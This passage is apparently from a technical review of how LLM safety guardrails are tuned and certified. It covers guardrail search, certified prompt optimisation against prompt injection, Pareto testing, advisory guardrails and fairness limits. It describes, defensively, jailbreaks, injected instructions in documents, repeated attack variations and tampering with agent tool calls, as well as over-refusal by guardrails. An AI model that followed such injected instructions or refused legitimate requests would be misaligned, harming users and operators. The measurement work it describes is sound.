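| Matzken and colleagues | – | Gender bias | Training data | – |
| Qian and colleagues | – | Biased requests | Requests for private details | – |
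| Agnihotri and colleagues | Harmlessness | – | – | Helpfulness, humour, quality of summaries |
| Vári-Kakas and colleagues | – | – | – | Helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness |
| Huang and colleagues | Harmlessness | – | – | Helpfulness, truthfulness |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | Harmlessness | – | – | Helpfulness and seven other qualities |

Equal treatment is hard to add because these methods learn from pairs of answers to one prompt, and a single pair can't show that the model refuses one group more often. For the same reason, a conflict rate can't show whether equal treatment conflicts with safety.

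Floors may offer a way around this because they apply to averages over many prompts. Suppose a developer requires a model to answer at least 95% of legitimate requests, and group B sends one request in six. The model could meet this floor by answering 98% of group A's requests and only 80% of group B's. A separate 95% floor for each group would prevent this. The developer would need to know the groups in the training and test data, but the finished model would not need to know which group a user belongs to. This avoids one of the main objections to separate thresholds in a filter.

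For privacy, the training data would need the same pairs of rightful recipients and strangers that a good test needs. If it contained only strangers, the model could learn to refuse everyone.

Each added minimum requirement rules out some models that would otherwise be acceptable, and there may be no model that meets them all. The developer would then have to lower one of the minimums, and the training method can't determine which one.

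## Choosing guardrail settings under limits on error

An operator who can't retrain the base model can still adjust the guardrail around it. People usually choose the threshold, the wording of the instructions and the filters by hand, but some researchers search for good settings automatically. An operator can also limit one kind of error and look for the most useful setting within that limit, much as MOPO does with floors in training.

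### Searching through 48 combinations

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tuned the guardrails around Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off:

- a bypass rule, against following requests to get around the safety rules
- a role-play rule, against pretending to be an unsafe system
- a general ban on writing malware
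- refusal patterns for particular kinds of harmful code

A classifier could also filter the answers. It was either off or replaced an answer with a fixed refusal if the answer's harm score reached a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. This gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 settings. The paper calls the 0.8 threshold "strict" and the 0.5 threshold "mild", but 0.8 blocks fewer answers.

Each setting c gets a list of four results, all of which should be low:

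J(c) = (malware requests that succeed, jailbreaks that succeed, benign prompts that get a harmful answer, delay)

Abdulkadir tried all 48 settings on 50 prompts of each type, which took 7,200 runs. He then tested a faster method using Optuna, an open-source program that chooses each new trial based on the results so far. Optuna needs a single number to minimise, so he combined the results:

score = 0.4 × malware + 0.4 × jailbreaks + 0.1 × benign + 0.1 × delay

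Optuna ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir retested the best five settings on the full sets. These settings did about as well as the best ones from the full search. He reports that Optuna took an eighth of the time and about a tenth of the evaluations that the full search needed. Counting the retests, Optuna used 1,470 evaluations, or about a fifth of the full search's total.

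### Picking out the Pareto-optimal settings

A weighted score hides the trade-offs between the results, but an operator can see them by listing the Pareto-optimal settings. The published results cover 47 of the 48 settings, and only four of these are Pareto-optimal on the three error rates. The table compares those four with two other settings.

| Instructions | Filter threshold | Malware succeeds | Jailbreak succeeds | Harmful answer to benign prompt | Average seconds | Pareto-optimal on errors? |
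|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% | 8.6 | No |
| Bypass, role-play | 0.5 | 38% | 90% | 30% | 8.0 | Yes |
| Role-play, refusal patterns | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 20% | 7.4 | Yes |
| Bypass, role-play, refusal patterns | 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 16% | 7.6 | Yes |
| Bypass, role-play, malware ban | 0.5 | 44% | 88% | 22% | 8.0 | Yes |
| All four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% | 7.7 | No |

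Turning on all four instructions is worse than using just the role-play rule and the refusal patterns. It does equally well on malware and jailbreaks, but gives more harmful answers to benign prompts and is slower. An operator can therefore rule it out, but still has to choose among the four Pareto-optimal settings. Including delay as a criterion would add two more settings to that list, one of which is the fastest and has no filter.

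The differences between these four settings are too small to rely on. With 50 prompts, each prompt changes the measured rate by 2 percentage points, and a measured rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. A new sample of prompts could easily produce a different list.

The measurements have other problems. Abdulkadir describes harmful answers to benign prompts as a proxy for over-refusal, but a guardrail that refused every benign prompt would do well on this measure. He also used the same classifier to filter the answers and to judge them, and acknowledges that its blind spots affect both the filter and the results.

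This may explain why jailbreaks seem to succeed 90% of the time even with the filter on. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter replaces every answer that the classifier scores at 0.5 or above with a refusal. If the evaluation used the same cutoff, which the paper doesn't specify, the only answers it could still count as harmful are those refusals. The classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, so an alarming prompt could give even a refusal a high score. Many of these "successful" jailbreaks may therefore be attacks that the filter blocked.

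*MoMHa* (2026) also searches over the set-up around a model, with accuracy, safety and the number of tokens as its objectives. But the best trade-off a search finds may still be unacceptable. No setting in Abdulkadir's study reduced the success rate of malware requests below 38%, so an operator with a limit of 10% would have to reject every setting.

### How many test attacks a limit requires

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, start from such a limit. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model whose instructions tell it to answer "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". Many companies' models give no usable score with the answer, so there is no threshold to adjust and the operator can only change the instructions. The goal is to find the instructions p that do the following:

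maximise U(p), subject to R(p) ≤ α

Here U is the share of legitimate items that the guardrail allows, R is the share of attacks that it misses, and α is the operator's limit on R. Nobody can measure R in advance because it covers future traffic, so the researchers require only that R stays within the limit with a stated level of confidence.

As described earlier, catching all of 299 attacks shows with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses fewer than 1%. This holds for one setting that the operator chose before the test, and 299 is the smallest whole number n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 5%:

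n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

If the guardrail misses one attack, the operator needs to test it on 473 attacks. The attacks also have to be independent, because 299 rewordings of the same attack would be much weaker evidence.

Testing 20 settings and picking the best one gives luck more chances. Suppose all 20 miss slightly more than 1% of attacks, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of settings:

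n ≥ ln(0.05/20) / ln(0.99) = 596.1

The operator now needs 597 attacks, and can use the same ones for all 20 settings. The number grows slowly as settings are added, and 200 settings would need only 826. This approach of testing each setting against the limit and correcting for the number of tests comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) had already used it to choose a prompt for a language model from a fixed list.

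Even a setting that misses only one attack in 1,000 has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 597 attacks and failing the test. An operator who expects some misses needs to use a larger test or accept a higher limit.

### Two ways to find a certified prompt

Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures, CPS and CRISP. Both use 20% of the labelled data to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final check.

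CPS finishes writing the prompts before it certifies any:

1. An existing prompt-writing program, GEPA, writes 20 candidate prompts from different random samples of the training data.
2. CPS tests each one on the certification attacks and calculates an upper bound on its miss rate, with the Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates.
3. It keeps the prompts whose upper bound is within the limit.
4. Among these, it picks the prompt that allows the most legitimate items. If none qualifies, it returns nothing.

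The bound in step 2 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the calculation above to tests with some misses. Jawad and colleagues used 90% confidence, so each of the 20 candidates has a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly. To meet a 10% limit, a prompt could miss at most 67 of the 903 certification attacks in their larger dataset, or 7.4%. In the smaller dataset, it could miss only 5 of 149, or 3.4%.

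CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. CRISP instead uses the test results to write better prompts. It runs for up to 20 rounds, and each round can produce two new prompts. One is a rewrite of the most useful certified prompt, with examples of legitimate items it blocked. The other is a rewrite of the safest uncertified prompt, with examples of attacks it missed. All the examples come from the training data.

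The danger is that a search that keeps using the same certification data will start to fit that data. CRISP therefore restricts what the search learns from it, using an existing method called Guess-and-Check:

1. It calculates an upper bound from the training data. If this is over the limit, the prompt fails and the certification data stays unused.
2. Otherwise it calculates the bound from the certification data. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, the search receives only the training bound.
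3. If not, the search receives a rounded result, which reveals more and uses up more of the 10% allowance for error.

The search ends early if the allowance runs out. CRISP adjusts the allowance after every check, so the overall guarantee holds even though each prompt depends on earlier results.

The table shows the final check with GPT-5.4-mini as the guardrail. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in outside text such as documents, and Deepset contains attacks in the user's own message. In each pair, the first number is the share of attacks missed and the second is the share of legitimate items allowed.

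| Limit on missed attacks | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None certified | 1% / 78% | None certified | 4% / 94% |
| 20% | None certified | 14% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Across two language models, CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 cases and CPS in eight, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CPS can still be the better choice. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA and a limit of 10%, CPS allowed 84% of legitimate items and CRISP only 58%, because CRISP's prompt was much stricter than the limit required.

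The researchers also repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits of the data. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 runs at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit, and none of these prompts exceeded its limit in the final check. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, respectively. The method therefore seems cautious, which protects against attacks but blocks some legitimate items unnecessarily.

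These limits are loose for a security system. BIPIA has enough attacks to test a 1% limit, but to pass, a CPS prompt could miss at most one of the 903. The guarantee for legitimate items is looser still, since with 20 candidates on BIPIA it only places the chosen prompt within about 12 points of the best certified one.

Trained classifiers can be certified too. PIGuard, a small classifier for such attacks, missed about 44 of the 294 BIPIA attacks (15%) in the final check and allowed 86% of the legitimate items, about the same as CRISP at the 20% limit. If the operator had chosen PIGuard in advance, this result would be enough to certify a miss rate below 20% with 95% confidence. CRISP is more useful when the operator must enforce a new policy for which no trained classifier exists.

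### Several limits at once

Jawad and colleagues certify only the limit on missed attacks and leave limiting wrongly blocked items at the same time to future work. For classifiers that produce a score, *ConformalGuard* (2026) picks a threshold that keeps the rate of wrongly blocked items, or false positives, within a target. With a 1% target, the alternatives in its tests missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one exceeded it by 3 points.

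Certifying several limits together needs less correction than one might expect. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, test each limit separately and accept a setting only if it passes every test. For each limit, they calculate a p-value, which is the highest probability of a result this good if the setting actually breaks that limit. The largest of these decides:

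p = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_c)

Suppose a setting must miss fewer than 1% of attacks and wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate requests, but it actually blocks 8% of them. To be accepted, it must pass a test for each limit, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for blocked requests. Having to pass the test for missed attacks as well can't raise that chance. The operator therefore has to correct for the number of settings tested, but not for the number of limits.

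Their method, Pareto Testing, can also avoid the correction for the number of settings:

1. On one part of the data, the operator finds the Pareto-optimal settings and ranks them by how likely they are to pass.
2. On fresh data, the operator tests them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure.

The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it passes the first bad one in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. With no misses, 299 fresh attacks would again be enough for a 1% limit, but ranking the settings requires separate data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same rule for thresholds, which have a natural order from strict to lenient. Prompts have no such order, so the operator has to rank them first.

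Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method on speeding up text classifiers without losing too much accuracy, not on guardrails. The same statistics would apply to a guardrail, but there might be no setting that meets every limit, in which case the method would not certify any.

### Why the guarantee lapses when traffic changes

These guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose 90% of the attacks in the test are direct and 10% are hidden in documents, and the guardrail misses 0.5% of the direct ones and 5% of the hidden ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.95%, within a 1% limit. If attackers later hide half of their attacks in documents, the miss rate rises to 2.75%, although the guardrail hasn't changed.

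A change in format can do more damage. Attaching harmless documents raised Llama Guard 4's miss rate by about 19 points, so a certificate based on queries alone would not be valid for a system that retrieves documents. A new version of the language model behind the guardrail would also invalidate the certificate. If the number of attacks rose but their mix stayed the same, the miss rate would still be within the certified limit, although more attacks would get through.

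The guarantee also covers only single attempts, and real attackers can try again. If each variation of an attack has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 variations has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts with 30 BIPIA attacks and up to 100 variations of each. With the CRISP prompt for the 10% limit, at most 7% of the attacks had a variation that got through, compared with about 80% for prompts from two programs that only maximise accuracy. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is only two attacks, and the certificate doesn't cover this kind of test.

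An operator therefore has to repeat the certification on recent, newly labeled traffic. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cover shifts, but an operator can't correct for a kind of attack that nobody has used yet.

### Advising the base model instead of blocking

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guardrail to advise the base model, whereas the guardrails described so far block whatever they flag. The guardrail, GuardAdvisor, is a 7-billion-parameter model that labels each request as harmful or harmless and explains why. It can also attach a warning to a harmless request, for example that the text is full of typos or that the user wants live weather data, which the base model can't check. A harmless request that needs no warning goes to the base model unchanged. Otherwise the system adds the explanation to the request, and the base model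 decides how to answer.

This could reduce over-refusal because a false alarm no longer has to end in a refusal. In one published example, the user wants erotic writing, and the advice leads the base model to write a non-explicit romantic scene. In another, the base model answers a factual question about reproductive health.

Huang and colleagues say their method substantially reduces over-refusal, but these two examples are the only direct evidence. They did not count how often the complete system refuses legitimate requests with and without advice. GuardAdvisor's own accuracy was 95.1% on harmless requests and 86.0% on harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 57.1% and 96.1%, so as a gate it would wrongly block far more harmless requests. But a gate built on WildGuard, another safety classifier, would do nearly as well as GuardAdvisor on harmless requests (91.7%) and better on harmful ones (89.1%).

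The training data had a large effect on this balance. After ordinary fine-tuning, GuardAdvisor correctly classified 69.0% of harmless requests and 97.8% of harmful ones. Reinforcement learning with more varied and better balanced data raised accuracy by 26 points on harmless requests and lowered it by 12 points on harmful ones.

GuardAdvisor's advice did improve GPT-4o-mini's answers to some harmless requests. A language model compared the answers with and without the advice. On noisy text, the advised answers won 63% of the comparisons and lost 34%. On questions that test honesty about the model's limits, they won 69% and lost 28%. But bad advice can make answers worse. When GPT-4o wrote the advice for noisy text, the advised answers won only 39% and lost 59%.

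The extra delay was small. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, it was 2.7% when one request in 1,000 was harmful and 8.3% when one in ten was. With Qwen2.5 7B, the delays were 2.3% and 10.1%. These figures assume that only harmful requests need a second run of the base model. Harmless requests with a warning also need one, so a service whose users make many typos could be slower.

### If the base model ignores the advice

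A blocked request can't produce a harmful answer, but advice works only if the base model follows it. Let β be the highest probability that the base model gives a harmful answer to a request that GuardAdvisor has labelled harmful. Compared with blocking,

added risk ≤ β × share of requests labelled harmful

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and GuardAdvisor flags 86 of them. A gate would stop all 86, but a base model that ignores the advice 10% of the time would give harmful answers to about 9 of them. The 14 harmful requests that GuardAdvisor misses reach the base model either way. GuardAdvisor would also flag up to 487 of the 9,900 harmless requests. If the base model answered all of these properly, the operator would avoid about 57 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer. That is probably a good trade for a writing assistant, but a bad one if the harmful answers could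 help someone build a weapon.

Huang and colleagues never measured β, so the real trade-off is unknown. They argue that β is very small because a clear explanation makes the base model more likely to refuse. This is plausible for accidental problems, but an attacker could write a prompt telling the model to disregard any advice that follows.

They also show that the system would be exactly as safe as a gate if it forced the base model to refuse every request labelled harmful. But it would then be a gate, with the same needless refusals, so the method can't both guarantee this level of safety and reduce over-refusal.

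An operator could estimate β by testing the base model on flagged harmful requests. Even if none of the answers were harmful, the paper's very cautious formula would require 18,445 requests to show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%. The exact calculation for tests without errors requires only 299.

### Fairness and privacy as limits

None of the three main studies set a limit on unequal treatment.

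| | What it improves | Certified limit | Fairness between groups | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkadir | Malware, jailbreaks, harmful answers to benign prompts, delay | None | No | No |
| Jawad and colleagues | Legitimate items allowed | Missed attacks | No | Separate test |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct labels and matching explanations | None | No | One of the topics labelled harmful |

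Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness "may mask unequal error rates across user groups". In their privacy test, the guardrail had to block answers that disclose sensitive information. With a limit of 30%, the CPS prompt missed 15% of the disclosures and the CRISP prompt missed 22%, and both allowed at least 96% of the safe answers. The guardrail received only the request, the answer and a fixed list of protected details. It couldn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate disclosure because it had no information about who was entitled to the details.

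Both requirements can be written as limits. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) includes fairness across groups among the properties that such a method could control. An operator choosing among 20 settings could look for the one that allows the most legitimate requests while meeting the limits below. The limits and test sizes are invented. The last column gives the most errors a setting could make and still pass at 95% confidence with the Bonferroni correction.

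| Error | Limit | Test cases | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 1% | 597 | 0 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, group A | 5% | 500 | 11 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, group B | 5% | 500 | 11 |
| Personal details sent to a stranger | 1% | 597 | 0 |
| Personal details withheld from a rightful recipient | 5% | 500 | 11 |

The test needs 2,694 labelled cases. Each added limit gives a good setting another chance to fail, though it doesn't make the other tests stricter. If a setting's true rate is 2% for each of the three errors limited to 5%, it would pass each of those three tests about 70% of the time, but all three only about a third of the time.

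Each group needs its own limit for the same reason it needs its own floor in training. If a group sends a share s of the legitimate requests, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/s for that group.

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) derived this formula for agents' tool calls. A payment, for example, has separate fields for the amount and the recipient's account, and an attacker who changes the account can steal the money. Such high-risk fields made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% would allow attackers to change about 8% of them. The researchers gave each type of field its own limit. With a 1% limit on high-risk fields, harmful changes got through in an average of at most 0.3% of all such fields, including those that nobody attacked, for each of six models. But the method's utility score was only 9% to 15%, whereas another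 method scored 23% to 43% and let harmful changes through in as many as 21% of the fields.

Even if each group has its own 5% limit, one could have an error rate of 0.5% and another 4.5%. An operator can limit the gap itself, and Zollo and colleagues provide bounds for differences between groups, but certifying a small gap takes a lot of data. For example, if a single setting chosen in advance blocks exactly 3% of 1,000 legitimate requests from each of two groups, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true gap is below about 1.3 percentage points.

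Small groups are the hardest to protect. Rahman and colleagues found at most 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials in each calibration set. Even with no errors on 22 examples, an operator could only certify an error rate below about 13% at 95% confidence, far above 1%. They combine the rarest types of field and give them a shared limit. An operator could do the same with small groups of users, but a shared limit can again hide a high error rate in one of them.
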